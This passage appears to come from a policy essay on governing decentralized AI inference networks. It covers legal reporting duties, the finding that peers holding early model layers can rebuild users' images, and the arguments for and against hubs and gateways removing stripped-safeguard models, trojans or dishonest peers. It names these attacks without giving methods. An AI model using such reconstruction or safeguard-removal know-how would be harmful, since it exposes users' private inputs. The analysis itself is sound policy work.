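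The duty to report begins only when the provider actually knows of apparent abuse material, and the law doesn't require anyone to search for it. The duty covers pictures and video, child sex trafficking, and attempts to entice a child, but not written stories. A peer that handles only hidden states will rarely know of such material. But Luo, Chang and colleagues showed that peers with the early layers can rebuild a user's picture. A volunteer who rebuilt a picture to filter it could gain the knowledge that triggers the duty, and might create an illegal image. Knowingly and willfully failing to report can bring a fine of up to $600,000 even for a small provider, so volunteers have a reason not to look. A probe that produces only a score carries less of this risk, though a high score might still count as knowledge.

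### Whether to enforce rules at these points

The case for acting at hubs and gateways is that they are few and easy to find, and some already have staff who enforce rules. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, grants that determined criminals can remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he told Stokel-Walker that distributing models without safeguards to everyone is a different matter. If a hub stopped hosting models advertised for attacks, those models would be slightly harder to get for people who would never make their own.

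The objection is that this restores the control such networks were built to avoid. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that activists need open-weight models to resist authoritarian governments. A government that can order a hub to remove hacking models can also order it to remove a model that answers questions about a banned party. Control is also becoming more concentrated. Nvidia has bought Hugging Face, according to Stokel-Walker. OpenRouter announced in November that it now powers inference on Hugging Face.

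The objection has little force when a gateway removes a dishonest peer. Users want a provider that leaks their prompts removed, and they lose only a service they would have rejected themselves. The objection is much stronger against rules about what users may ask, because users have no say in them and the gateway has to read their prompts to enforce them. It applies partly to hubs, which protect downloaders when they remove a trojan but restrict them for the sake of others when they remove an uncensored model.

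Published reasons and a right of appeal would limit abuse of these powers, and the EU already requires both of large platforms. Competition between gateways would limit it further, because wrongly banned users could switch to another gateway, but rightly banned users could switch too.
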